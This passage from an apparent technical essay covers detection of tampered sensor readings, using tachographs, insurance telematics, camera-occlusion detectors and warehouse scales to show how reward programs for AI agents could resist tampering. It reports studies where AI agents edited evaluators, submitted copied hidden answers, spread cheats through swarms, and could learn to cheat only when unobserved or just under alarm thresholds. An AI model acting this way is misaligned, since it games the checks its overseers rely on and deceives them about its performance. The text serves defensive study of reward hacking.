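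Their method also needs a trustworthy record from before the detector left, so inspectors who later think of a new setting to test have nothing to compare it with. Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026), in *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, propose comparing the returned detector with another that has stayed in the laboratory. They used three detectors from two manufacturers and took 100 spectra of 30 seconds each at shared random settings. On one day a week, the altered software had a 50% chance of counting each gamma ray twice.

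When the researchers compared a detector with its own earlier record, genuine spectra consistently scored about 0.6, and a fixed threshold separated them from falsified ones. The score was below 1 because of how the researchers processed the spectra. When they compared two different detectors, even genuine spectra differed, typically scoring between 3 and 15. These scores varied with a setting called pulse width, so no single threshold worked. But when the researchers plotted the scores against pulse width, those for genuine spectra followed a curve, and those for falsified spectra lay clearly above it.

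The researchers judged this by eye, so the experiment gives no false alarm rate or miss rate. The tampering was also crude, adding 50% to the counts. A 10% increase might well be indistinguishable from the ordinary differences between detectors.

A warehouse could test its scale in a similar way by having a motor lower a known weight onto the plate at random times. The robot must not be able to tell the test from ordinary work. If the motor hums before every test, the robot loses reward for tampering during the hum but still earns it for tampering at other times. Training could then produce a robot that leaves the scale alone only when it hears the motor, much like the diesel cars.

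### Detecting a covered lens

Some tampering shows up in the readings themselves, without a special test. A covered camera lens, for example, usually produces a dull picture with little detail. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, built a detector that looks for this. For each video frame, it calculates the average brightness $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the average difference $g$ between neighbouring pixels. It compares them with $\mu^\star$ and $g^\star$, the averages over recent clean frames. In their main test, it reported a cover if

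$$g < 0.45\,g^\star \quad\text{and}\quad 20 < |\mu-\mu^\star| \le 45,$$

provided the picture was neither very dark nor very bright. The upper limit on the brightness change helps to exclude ordinary changes in lighting. Frames that raise an alarm never enter the clean averages. Otherwise, a cover left in place would soon count as normal.

The main test used 320 short clips, half of them with simulated tampering. The detector caught 93.8% of the cases in which the camera was covered but only 48.8% of those in which the whole scene suddenly changed, so it missed 28.7% of the tampering overall. Its false alarm rate was 6.9%, mostly because of lighting changes. In a separate set of 80 clips with a moved camera, it flagged 3, the same rate as for clean clips.

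The detector did far worse on 4.5 million frames from a public collection of surveillance video. It flagged normal frames more often than tampered ones, at 4.9% versus 2.8% on one camera and 3.9% versus 2.1% on the other. Most of the tampering was of kinds the detector wasn't built for, such as blurring or moving the camera. It caught 41% of the 22 events that it was built for.

It raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of separate recordings without tampering. That is too little data to rule out a true rate as high as 0.33 an hour, or about eight a day.

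The simulated hand that hovered between the camera and the object would probably have passed this check, because it hid the part of the scene that mattered but left the rest of the picture sharp.

### A faithful picture of a false scene

The table compares what a case, a signature and an active test can do at each of the six places where a reading can become false.

| Point of attack | Case that shows opening | Signature | Active test |
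|---|---|---|---|
| The scene in front of the sensor | No protection | No protection | Helps if the test changes the scene |
| The sensor itself | Reveals interference inside the case | No protection | Reveals faults under the conditions tested |
| The connection | No protection | Reveals altered readings | Helps if the response takes the same route |
| The processing | Protects only what is inside the case | Helps with attestation | Helps if the test covers the whole chain |
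| The identity of the measured party | No protection | Identifies the device but not its user | No protection |
| The time of recording | No protection | Rejects old readings | No protection |

Suppose the warehouse camera has an unbreakable case, signs every image and passes every self-test. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, the image is $O(S;\Theta)$, where $S$ is the scene and $\Theta$ the camera's set-up. Let $s$ be a scene with a properly closed box and $s'$ a scene with an open box that looks closed because of glare. If

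$$O(s;\Theta) = O(s';\Theta),$$

then the computer receives the same image in both cases, each time with a valid signature. Any reward program that relies on this image has to give both boxes the same reward.

The company needs information that differs between the two scenes. A camera at another angle might provide it, but the scale won't, because both boxes weigh the same. An active test that changes the scene might also work. For example, the company could switch off the ceiling lights for a moment and take a second picture by the light of a lamp at the side, which would remove the glare and show the open lid.

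The tachograph has the same weakness. Someone could disconnect the motion sensor from the gearbox, and the sensor would then correctly measure that nothing was turning. The Joint Research Centre lists this as a threat but relies on protections outside the certified sensor, such as a seal on the joint and regular inspections. The vehicle unit also compares the speed measured by the sensor with satellite data.

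### Locked evaluators in software

So far, the evidence on how AI agents respond to such protections comes from software. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) had language models improve small machine-learning systems. Each agent could edit every file in its workspace, including the evaluator, the script that measured the system's performance. Without being told to, the agents tried to alter the evaluator in about half of the episodes, and they succeeded where nothing prevented this.

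The researchers instead calculated the score with a clean copy outside the workspace, which is like moving the scale's electronics out of the robot's reach. No attempt succeeded, but the median run took 25–31% longer.

The figure of one half needs some caution. The study used two small, older models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, on three tasks. It counted any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, so some attempts may have been clumsy programming. The episodes were also split evenly between two agent designs, and the average could hide a large difference between them.

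Atinafu and Cohen also wrote scripted attacks to find out what locking the evaluator would not prevent. With the evaluator locked, a script that tried to read the test answers during training still succeeded every time. Blocking access to the answers without locking the evaluator left the evaluator open to tampering. Only both measures together stopped the scripted attacks, although the agents themselves never tried to read the answers.

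*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which an evaluator that ran separately from the agent still gave full reward for a false pass. In one, the agent had to prove a theorem, and its submission contained a setting that turned off part of the proof check. In the other, the agent had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer, but it found the hidden answers online and submitted them in the required format. The evaluator worked correctly, but it couldn't detect the copying from the final result alone, because a copied answer looks the same as one the agent worked out.

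Zheng and colleagues examined 456 runs chosen from more than 31,000 public ones to find which exploits a separate evaluator would have prevented. They sorted the weaknesses into seven kinds. For four of them, including access to hidden answers and control over the evaluator's files, separation would have prevented the exploit in 82–95% of the affected tasks. It would have prevented none for two other kinds, tests that accept work which misses the purpose of the task and evaluators that treat a crash or missing output as a pass. The warehouse would have this last problem if its software kept the previous "box closed" result whenever the camera sent no image.

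Testing a sensor only at the start of a job may not be enough, because agents typically made their first exploit attempt about 60% of the way through a run, after a good deal of legitimate work.

Zheng and colleagues then built a checker that used the evaluation system's own records, such as which files had reached the evaluator and where the score had come from. It reached a verdict in 126 of 144 test runs and was right in 96% of those. It wrongly flagged 3 of the 84 honest runs. It classified none of the 60 exploit runs as clean, but it left 8 undecided and failed to attribute the exploit to the agent in 2 others. A language model given only the agent's side of the run and the final result was right 36% of the time.

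## Comparing two sensors that measure the same thing

British inspectors once stopped a 40-tonne lorry near the M62 motorway. It had just driven into their check site, but its tachograph showed no driving then. They found a magnet on the motion sensor at the gearbox. According to Commercial Motor's *Tampering with evidence* (2010), the driver pleaded guilty in October 2009 and had to pay £200 in fines and costs.

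A magnet disrupts the sensor's signal from outside, so the seals stay intact. The inspectors could tell that the record was false because they had a second source of information about the same event. A second sensor allows the same comparison on every trip. It can also expose tricks that nobody foresaw, if they affect only one of the two sensors. James Firth of Britain's Freight Transport Association told Commercial Motor that nobody had predicted that a simple magnet could defeat a digital tachograph.

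In the first three months of 2010, police found magnets on 30% of the foreign-registered lorries they checked. They targeted these checks, so the share among all lorries was probably much lower.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* (2009) had already required motion sensors to be protected against magnets, as they still must be. It also required the tachograph to check the sensor against at least one independent source. If the sensor showed zero speed for more than a minute while the other source showed movement, the tachograph had to record a "vehicle motion conflict". Both requirements applied from October 2012, but operators could keep using tachographs installed earlier if they still worked.

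The compulsory check covered only a speed of zero. Manufacturers could choose whether to compare other speeds, so a sensor that showed 40 km/h when the true speed was 80 might raise no alarm.

### The smart tachograph's speed test

New lorries have carried a "smart" tachograph with a satellite receiver since June 2019. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) requires it to compare the speed from the motion sensor with the speed from the satellites. At least every 10 seconds, the vehicle unit calculates the residual

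$$d = |v_{\text{sensor}} - v_{\text{satellite}}|.$$

Five minutes of movement give 30 residuals. The unit sorts them from smallest to largest, drops the six largest and averages the other 24:

$$M = \frac{1}{24}\sum_{i=1}^{24} d_{(i)}.$$

$M$ is a trimmed mean, although the regulation calls it a median. Dropping the largest values keeps a brief disturbance, such as hard braking, from raising an alarm. The unit records a motion conflict if $M$ stays above 10 km/h for five uninterrupted minutes of movement.

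Suppose a lorry travels at a steady 80 km/h and its motion sensor suddenly shows zero. Each new residual is 80. The first six have no effect, because the unit drops them. After $k$ false readings, if the honest residuals are zero, the average is

$$M = \frac{80\,(k-6)}{24}.$$

Nine false readings give an average of exactly 10 km/h, which isn't above the limit, and ten give 13.3. In practice the residuals from genuine readings are nearer 1 km/h, so nine false readings are enough. The average therefore crosses the limit after about 90 to 100 seconds. It must then stay above the limit for five minutes, so the unit records the conflict roughly six and a half minutes after the false zeros began. This assumes the unit counts the lorry as moving because the satellite data show movement. The delay is harmless in a lorry, since a driver who wants to hide illegal driving has to hide hours of it.

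Smaller errors can pass indefinitely. If the sensor understates a speed $v$ by a fraction $u$, every residual is $uv$, and so is the average. At 50 km/h, an understatement of 20% gives

$$M = 0.20 \times 50 = 10\ \text{km/h},$$

which doesn't exceed the limit. At 80 km/h, the largest understatement that passes is 12.5%. This hardly affects the record of driving hours, because a lorry that appears to travel at 40 km/h still counts as driving.

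An undetected error would matter much more if an AI agent's reward rose with the measured speed. The agent could then overstate its speed by 10 km/h in every reading without setting off an alarm. Training would favour overstatements closer and closer to that limit, because they would earn the most reward. An engineer choosing the threshold for a comparison therefore has to consider that it is also the largest error an agent can profit from without being detected.

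The 2016 rules also suspend the comparison when the receiver has no position, and they treat missing satellite data as a fault only after three hours in a moving vehicle. The second version of the smart tachograph reduces this weakness by adding a third source. Logistics UK, a trade association, says the unit has its own motion sensor, which works independently of the satellites and the gearbox. If this sensor detects movement and the gearbox sensor doesn't, the unit records a conflict.

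Newly registered vehicles covered by the driving-time rules have needed the second version of the smart tachograph since August 2023, according to the European Commission's *TRACE II Tachograph Enforcement Guidance* (2023). The amendment published by EU Monitor extended those rules to goods vehicles above 2.5 tonnes on international journeys from 1 July 2026.

### Trials with three cars

Borio, Cano and Baldini (2018), in *Speed Consistency in the Smart Tachograph*, tried the speed test for the EU's Joint Research Centre. They put satellite receivers in three cars and read each car's own speed from its diagnostic port. Two cars repeatedly drove a loop around the centre's campus in Italy, and the third drove about 130 km of motorway in each test. The researchers collected more than ten hours of data. They used cars rather than a heavy lorry because of cost and logistics, and they used the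 diagnostic port in place of a tachograph's gearbox sensor.

The two speeds usually agreed to within 2 or 3 km/h. Individual residuals sometimes approached 10 km/h, often while a car was slowing down, but the trimming removed them. On the campus, the averages stayed below 1 km/h. Inside GNSS's *Speed Verification in the Smart Tachograph*, a shorter account by the same team, adds a motorway test in which the averages stayed below 2 km/h even with a cheap smartphone receiver.

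The ten-hour test produced no false alarms, but a test that short could miss a true rate of one every four hours. The wide gap between 2 and 10 km/h is better evidence that false alarms are rare, at least on open roads. The researchers left dense cities, where tall buildings disturb satellite reception, for later work.

The researchers also examined sensor failures not caused by tampering. In a 670-metre tunnel, the receiver lost the satellites for about 28 seconds. It repeated the last speed for 10 seconds and then reported zero. Only a few of the 30 residuals were wrong, so the average barely changed. When the researchers artificially lengthened the gap, the trimmed mean could tolerate 60 seconds of incorrect zeros. A true median could tolerate 150 seconds, but it would be just as tolerant of deliberately falsified zeros.

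To imitate a crude replay of old satellite signals, Borio and colleagues shifted one speed record in time against the other. A delay has no effect at constant speed. When the speed changes, the residual is roughly

$$d \approx \text{delay} \times \text{acceleration}.$$

If a car brakes by 2 km/h every second, a five-second delay produces a residual of 10 km/h. In the trials, the trimmed mean first crossed the limit at a delay of about 6 seconds on the campus and 10 seconds on the motorway, where speeds were steadier. Inside GNSS puts the limit for all three cars at about 5 seconds.

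In both accounts, the researchers counted an alarm as soon as the average passed 10 km/h, but the regulation requires five minutes above that limit. Their finding of no false alarms still holds under the regulation, because its test is slower to raise an alarm. However, the detection delays they report are too short. A replay that pushed the average over the limit during one spell of braking would count as detected in the trials but wouldn't trigger a recorded conflict on the road.

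### How many sensors can be false

When two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. An inspector can find out by looking at the gearbox, whereas a reward program that has to score an attempt immediately may need to work out the true value from the readings.

In the simplest case, $n$ sensors measure the same number without error, and someone can make up to $k$ of them show anything. The true number is always recoverable only if

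$$k < \frac{n}{2}.$$

To see why, suppose half of the sensors show 5 kg and the other half show 6 kg. If half of the readings may be false, both weights fit the readings equally well, so we can't tell which is true. If fewer than half of the readings can be false, the true weight is the one that more than half of the sensors show.

For example, three scales under the same box show 5.0, 5.0 and 6.2 kg. If at most one scale is false, the box weighs 5.0 kg. If two might be false, they could be the two that agree. Even accurate scales differ slightly, so a program would take the middle reading. With one false scale out of three, the middle reading can't lie outside the range of the other two.

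| Sensors | Most false sensors that a disagreement will expose | Most false sensors that the others can outvote |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

Most machines carry sensors that measure different things, so the total number of sensors can be misleading. Only sensors that would respond differently to two situations can help the program tell them apart. The program needs at least $2k+1$ such sensors to outvote $k$ false ones, and $k+1$ to notice that something is wrong.

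The warehouse robot has a camera and a scale. Only the camera can detect whether the box is closed, because an open box weighs as much as a closed one. Once the box is closed, only the scale can detect its contents. There is then no second sensor to compare either reading with, so one false reading is enough to earn the reward.

Knowledge of how a machine moves can make up for some missing sensors. Andersson and Dán (2026), in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, simulated a cart that had to balance a pole. A wheel sensor measured the cart's position and speed, a camera measured its position and the pole's angle, and an inertial sensor measured acceleration and rotation. A detector compared the combined estimates with the motion expected from physics. If it raised alarms for both position and speed, the wheel sensor was the likely source,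 because only that sensor contributed to both. The program updated the probability that each sensor was giving false data and stopped using a sensor when that probability was too high.

If it was unclear whether a sensor was accurate, the program could also test the sensor by pushing the cart. It predicted the readings for an accurate sensor and for an inaccurate one, and chose the push for which the two predictions differed most. The readings after the push usually fitted one prediction better than the other.

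In one scenario, the wheel sensor and the inertial sensor both gave false readings for two seconds. A vote among three sensors would not have worked in that case, but the program quickly identified both false sensors. Over 50 simulated runs of each scenario, it dropped the pole far less often than the competing methods, which failed every time in the longer attacks. However, the false readings were simple fixed offsets, and subtler ones might have been harder to trace to a particular sensor.

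The simulation also assumed that the attacker couldn't control the cart's motor. But a robot that tampers with its own reward does control its motors, and it could learn to choose movements that keep the truth ambiguous. The warehouse would have to choose the test movements itself or use a separate motor.

### One act that fools both sensors

Andersson and Dán made their calculation manageable by assuming that an attack on one sensor doesn't make an attack on another more likely. In practice, that assumption is often wrong. In January 2009, British police and inspectors stopped a lorry travelling at 80 mph, although its speed limiter should have held it to 56 mph. The driver had used a magnet that interfered with both the limiter and the tachograph, as Commercial Motor reports. Comparing the two devices might have revealed nothing.

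Engineers call this a common cause. Suppose each of two sensors gives a false reading in a fraction $p$ of a robot's attempts, and a share $\beta$ of those false readings comes from something that affects both sensors. The probability that both are false in the same attempt is roughly

$$P(\text{both}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

If $p$ is one in 1,000 and false readings have no common cause, both sensors are false in one attempt in a million. If only a tenth of the false readings have a common cause, both are false in about one attempt in 10,000. A robot that practises a million times would then fool both sensors about 100 times instead of once. The actual number would be higher, because training makes a successful trick more frequent after the first few rewards.

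A good second sensor therefore depends on different physics, wiring and software from the first. A magnet at the gearbox has no effect on satellite signals, and a false satellite signal doesn't stop the gearbox turning. A second camera beside the warehouse's first one would be a poor choice because the same lamp could cause glare in both, and identical software would misread both images in the same way.

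Using different software does not guarantee a reliable check either. In the *CriticHack* experiments, two different reward models both led the robot to open the wrong drawer more often. Both measured progress from the same signs in the same kind of video, so their agreement would have given the engineers false confidence.

### Making the camera and scale check each other

The warehouse could use its existing camera to check the scale by filming the goods as they go into the box. Software would identify each item and add up the listed weights. If the listed weights totaled 1,240 grams and the scale showed 1,250, the residual would be 10 grams. If the robot leaned on the scale and added 300 grams, the residual would be 310, and the program could withhold the reward.

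Two sensors now respond to the contents, so a robot would have to fool both to get credit for missing goods. It would still have to fool only one to get credit for a box left open. A small side camera or a light beam across the top of the box could provide a second check on the lid.

Some faults could still affect both readings. Both pass through the same computer, so a fault in the connection could deliver the matching image and weight of an earlier, properly packed box. The fresh random number in each signed message would prevent that, but only if both sensors use it. An error in the list of product weights would cause a mismatch between the camera and scale readings for every properly packed box that contained the product, and the robot would learn to avoid packing it.

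The trimmed mean that works for lorries would be a bad choice here. If the program averaged the residuals over 30 boxes and dropped the six largest, a robot could falsify the readings for one box in five without raising an alarm. A lorry driver gains little from a minute of false data, whereas the robot gets a full reward for a single box with a false reading. The warehouse therefore has to judge each box separately and accept more false alarms. It could reduce them by weighing a suspicious box again with the robot's arm out of reach.

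How the program turns the two readings into a reward also matters. Suppose the robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance per attempt of happening on a trick that fools the camera, and the same chance of happening on a separate trick that fools the scale. If the program gives half a point for each sensor, the robot can learn the tricks one at a time, because each is rewarded on its own. If the program gives a reward only when both sensors indicate that the goods are in the box, the robot gets nothing for either trick alone. It would have to happen on both in the same attempt, which occurs about once in a million attempts if the tricks are independent.

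### An AI agent as the second witness

The warehouse might instead ask a second AI agent to watch the video and confirm that the robot packed the box properly. The second agent could notice things that no fixed rule covers, such as a gripper resting on the scale, but it can also learn from the agent it is supposed to check.

Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* illustrates the risk with 17 experiments in which agents copied cheats that an automatic check had accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Rejecting the neighbour's cheat gave little protection, and agents carried the habit over to new tasks.

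Suppose a witness would normally approve 2% of falsified boxes but approves 44% once it has seen the robot cheat. If an engineer had assumed that the witness and the robot err independently, 22 times as many falsified boxes would pass as the engineer expected. The real factor could be quite different, because the experiments measured whether agents cheated on their own tasks, not whether they approved someone else's cheating. The results are still a strong reason not to assume that two agents who can see each other's work will err independently.

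Agents may also cheat together because they were already alike. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that seem to have picked up bad behaviour from a shared message board. They were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the messages changed their behaviour. The distinction makes little difference for a witness. Two copies of one model can share an inclination to cheat without exchanging messages, so cutting the connection between them removes only one of the two causes.

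Some AI agents object when others cheat. The technology site tbreak reports that one agent in a Google DeepMind swarm of 100 found a way to get fake proofs past the automatic grader. The agents had solved 37 problems honestly. The trick then spread through a shared library and helped them clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, checking the fakes, warning others and filing complaints, but they couldn't stop the cheating because they had no way to enforce anything.

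A reward program could provide those means by withholding the reward when a witness objects. If 24% of the available agents would object to a falsified box, a random group of ten would include at least one of them about 94% of the time. In a majority vote, the other agents would nearly always outvote the objectors. Letting a single objection block the reward would catch more falsified boxes, but it would also cause more false alarms. If each of the ten witnesses wrongly objects to 2% of genuine boxes, and their mistakes are independent, the robot loses its reward for about 18% of those boxes.

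## Predicting an honest reading from physics and past data

When no second sensor measures the rewarded quantity, other signals can still provide evidence about it. For example, many car insurers offer discounts of up to 50% to customers who plug a small device into the car's diagnostic port. The device reads the speed from the car's computer once a second, and the insurer uses these readings to count hard brakes. Hard braking causes strong deceleration, so an accelerometer gives a range in which the reported change in speed should lie. An anomaly detection program learns how honest readings relate to a trusted signal, uses that signal to predict the next reading, and flags the actual reading if it falls outside the predicted range.

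### A trip at 157 mph on a laboratory bench

In *From Physical to Cyber*, Guan, Xu and colleagues (2016) connected the devices of seven American insurers to a simulator of a car's electronics. For about 80 minutes, the simulator reported a constant speed of 157 mph. All the insurers logged the trip and showed it on their websites. The researchers also recorded a real 10-mile drive and played it back once a day for a week, and the insurers logged seven identical trips.

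Guan and colleagues concluded that the insurers had no anomaly detection. That goes a little further than the evidence, since an insurer could show a trip to the customer and still mark it as suspicious internally. The experiment ended after three weeks, but the insurers calculated their first discounts after 30 days, so it didn't show that the false trips would have earned a discount.

A satellite receiver in the device would expose a recorded trip played back in a parked car, so the researchers also altered the data in a moving car. Progressive, one of the largest insurers in this market, counts a drop in speed of more than 7 mph within a second as dangerous. Equipment between the car and the insurer's device reduced each sharp drop to just below this limit. When the researchers braked hard on purpose, the devices registered no hard braking.

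### Acceleration as evidence about speed

The proposed defence puts an accelerometer inside the insurer's device, in a tamper-resistant case. The program can't calculate speed from acceleration alone, without the car's computer, because small errors add up. In one study of navigation by this method, the average error in position passed 150 metres within a minute. But errors don't have time to accumulate over a single second, so the accelerometer is accurate enough to check each change in speed.

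Let $y_t$ be the reported change in speed during second $t$, $\hat y_t$ the change predicted from the acceleration, and $\sigma$ the typical size of the difference in honest driving. The standardised residual is

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - \hat y_t}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose the accelerometer predicts a drop of 12 mph, the car reports a drop of 6, and honest errors are typically about 2 mph. The standardised residual is (12 − 6) / 2 = 3. If honest errors follow a normal distribution, a residual at least that large in either direction occurs about once in 370 honest readings.

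A machine with $m$ sensors produces $m$ residuals at a time, and their errors often rise and fall together. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, combine them into one number,

$$r^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1} r,$$

where $r$ lists the residuals and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how large the honest errors are and how they vary together. For honest readings this number averages $m$. Its distribution is a standard one if the errors are normal, so an engineer can look up the threshold for any desired false alarm rate.

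One prediction formula didn't fit the car data. The same acceleration went with quite different changes in speed, probably because potholes, engine vibration and other things that nobody measured disturbed the accelerometer. Guan and colleagues therefore used a mixture of regressions:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \pi_j\, N\!\left(y \mid x^{\mathsf T}\beta_j,\ \sigma_j^2\right)$$

Here $x$ contains the accelerations in three directions, averaged over the second. Each of the $J$ components is a separate linear prediction $x^{\mathsf T}\beta_j$ with its own spread $\sigma_j$ and weight $\pi_j$. One component might suit a smooth road and another a rough one, although the data has no road labels. Fitting produced ten components. The largest had half of the weight, and the others had between 3% and 8% each. The mixture gives a range of likely speed changes for each second, and the program flags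 a reported change outside that range.

The researchers fitted the model to honest trips only. Unlike detectors trained on known cheating, it needs no examples of cheating, so it could in principle catch a method that nobody has thought of. However, each car model needs its own version, because the diagnostic port, and with it the accelerometer, faces a different way in different cars.

Volunteers tested the system on 89 trips covering 1,034 miles, in cars from six manufacturers. In 40 of the trips, the drivers occasionally braked hard and the researchers' equipment flattened the reported drop in speed. The trips produced 90,434 records, one per second. The researchers fit the model to 14,170 of the honest records and tested it on the rest of the data. The false alarm rate was 0.032 and the miss rate was 0.013.

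The miss rate applies to hard brakes whose reported change in speed was flattened. These should be among the easier cases to detect, because a violent deceleration with little reported change in speed leaves a large residual. Someone who took 1 mph off each reported change would probably escape detection much more often.

### Three flags in four are false alarms

The equipment altered fewer than 1% of the readings. Even at a base rate of exactly 1%, the probability that a flagged reading is false is only

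$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.987}{0.01 \times 0.987 + 0.99 \times 0.032} \approx 0.24.$$

An honest driver would trigger a flag about every 31 seconds, or 115 times an hour. The 3.2% rate alone doesn't show this, because the frequency of false alarms also depends on how often the detector makes a decision. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues therefore recommend stating the average time between false alarms in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*.

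The insurer can wait for several flags in a row. The table assumes that 1% of runs are false throughout and the rest are entirely honest.

| Flags in a row needed for an alarm | Honest runs that raise an alarm | False runs that raise an alarm | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 98.7% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.10% | 97.4% | 91% |
| 3 | 0.0033% | 96.2% | 99.7% |

With three flags, an honest driver would set off an alarm about once in eight and a half hours of driving.

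These figures come from multiplying the error rates, for example $0.032^3$ for three false flags. That is correct only if the errors are independent, so that one false flag doesn't make the next more likely. A stretch of cobblestones could easily cause several false flags in a row. If each false flag had a 50% chance of leading to another, honest runs of three would raise an alarm 0.8% of the time, and only about 55% of alarms would be real.

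Guan and colleagues found that false flags were usually scattered over time, whereas true ones clustered during a hard brake. In the hard brake they present as typical, the detector missed only the last altered reading. They conclude that it would catch every hard brake and lead to no false accusations against drivers. The scattering of false flags supports the independence assumption, but they illustrate it with sample traces and don't report how often false flags came in runs.

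The warehouse robot would be harder to check this way because it earns its reward from one box at a time. The computer could weigh each box ten times, but the ten readings would share most of their errors, such as the added weight of a gripper resting on the scale.

### Adding up small errors

Waiting for a run of flags does nothing about errors too small to cause a flag. A running sum, which engineers call a CUSUM, can catch those if they persist. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, the manual for a statistics program, gives the version for errors in one direction:

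$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

The sum starts at zero, and the program raises an alarm when it exceeds a limit $h$. The program subtracts the allowance $k$ at every step, so honest residuals, which average zero, tend to bring the sum back down. Murguia and Ruths stress that the allowance must be large enough for this. Otherwise the sum grows past any limit even without tampering, and the false alarms never stop.

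Suppose the warehouse computer predicts each box's weight from the camera's view of the goods, and honest scale readings typically differ from the prediction by 10 grams. The robot's gripper now adds 10 grams to every reading, which helps slightly underweight boxes pass and makes the standardised residual average 1. A test that flags single residuals above 3 would take about 44 boxes to raise an alarm. A running sum with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ grows by about half a point per box and would take about 10. With normal errors, the running sum also raises fewer false alarms, about one in 940 honest boxes compared with one in 740 for the single test.

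Urbina and colleagues compared the running sum with the single-reading test in a room-sized water treatment plant built for experiments. They made a pump keep running after a stop command and falsely report that it had stopped. The water's acidity then drifted away from the prediction. With both tests set to a 1% false alarm probability, only the running sum detected the drift.

### What insurers have done since

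Guan and colleagues told the insurers what they had found and planned to work with them on the defence. There is no public sign that an insurer adopted it. The best recent evidence on the industry is *Telematics in Insurance* (2025), in which Qi, Woolway and colleagues reviewed 30 studies published between 2021 and 2024. Two of the team work at the British telematics firm Ticker. They found that only a few of the studies explicitly discussed problems with data quality. The team warns that a driver may switch off the tracking for a while to hide risky driving, and that the resulting gap looks much like an ordinary loss of satellite reception.

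Their review also suggests that the defence has become harder to use. Smartphones are a cheap alternative to installed devices, but the driver then controls the accelerometer, which was supposed to provide the trusted signal. A phone lying loose in a cup holder can record a sharp turn as a gentle one even when the driver isn't trying to cheat. Speeds from the satellites, the accelerometer and the car's computer also often disagree in honest driving. One of the reviewed studies therefore relied on the car's computer, the source that Guan and colleagues falsified.

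### Estimating how many records are false

A regulator may care more about how far the totals are wrong than about which records are false. *Recursive Binary Identification under Data Tampering and Non-Persistent Excitation* (Guo, Pei and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 140,000 emissions records from over 100 heavy diesel vehicles in Hefei, China. A neural network extracted patterns from the vehicles' data, and a statistical model used those patterns to predict whether emissions were above the legal limit.

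They assumed that tampering turns a share $p$ of the "over the limit" labels into "compliant" and a share $q$ of the compliant ones into "over the limit". If the true share over the limit is $s$, the reported share is

$$s' = (1-p-q)\,s + q.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0$, a reported share of 14% means the true share is 20%. If $p + q = 1$, the reported share is always $q$, so it provides no information about emissions.

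Their method estimates $p$ and $q$ by sending known labels through the same channel and counting how many arrive changed. The model then corrects for the tampering when it learns from the remaining labels. In their tests, methods that made this correction classified the records more accurately than methods that ignored tampering, though accuracy generally fell as tampering increased.

The researchers used real vehicle data but simulated the tampering by changing labels at random. A cheat would choose which labels to change, and would leave the test labels alone if they were recognisable. Guo and colleagues suggest varying the positions of the test labels to make them harder to spot.

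The correction would help a company estimate how many boxes its robots really pack, but it wouldn't repair the reward signal. Training needs a reward for each attempt, and the corrected total doesn't show which attempts had false readings. Even if the program rescaled all the rewards to make the average right, a robot would still get the same reward for an open box that looked closed as for a closed one.

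### A threshold with an error guarantee

The false alarm rates for the warehouse scale depended on normally distributed errors, and real errors often aren't normal. Conformal calibration avoids this assumption. The engineer collects $n$ honest readings and gives each a score for how unusual it is, such as the size of its residual. For a target false alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position

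$$\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

when the scores are in order from smallest to largest. With 999 honest readings and a target of 1%, that is the 990th. A new honest reading is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible places in the order, and only 10 of those are above the threshold. The false alarm rate is therefore at most 1%, whatever the shape of the distribution.

The argument requires the old and new scores to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would make no statistical difference. In *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when scores are not exchangeable, using hourly counts from 58 pedestrian counters in Melbourne. Their model predicted each count from earlier counts, the weather and the calendar. It also used a physical rule that people who walk into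 a junction must walk out unless they enter a building or a station. The score combined the prediction error with how much the estimated flows broke this rule.

The researchers set the threshold on data from the second half of 2022 and aimed for a false alarm rate of 1%. Over the next two years the actual rate was 2.4%, because pedestrian habits change with the seasons. They then let the threshold adapt:

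$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \rho\,(\alpha - e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the detector raised an alarm in hour $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\rho$ is a small step size. Too many alarms lower $\alpha_t$, which raises the threshold. The false alarm rate fell to 1.1%, but the guarantee now covered only the long-run average, not individual hours.

The pandemic was a harsher test because counts fell to about a tenth of their usual level without any tampering. In the first month, the adaptive detector raised false alarms in 42% of hours, compared with 68% for the fixed conformal threshold. The adaptive detector took 19 days to recover, and the fixed threshold took 88.

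The researchers also simulated tampering with five counters. The detector typically noticed replayed old counts after 15 hours and missed 3% of such cases within a week. When the false counts drifted away from the truth over 30 days, the detector took a median of 79 hours to notice and missed 26%. The researchers go further and call these slow drifts "effectively invisible" within a week, because the error in any one hour is smaller than the ordinary variation.

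### Staying inside the accepted range

Someone who knows the accepted range for their readings can falsify every reading and keep it just inside that range. The calculation would run on the cheat's own equipment, so the limited computing power of insurers' devices would not prevent it. Guan and colleagues considered this attack infeasible because of that limit, though their own equipment included a laptop.

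Training would lead an AI agent to the range by trial and error, as it would to the tachograph's 10 km/h limit, so the agent doesn't have to know the range in advance.

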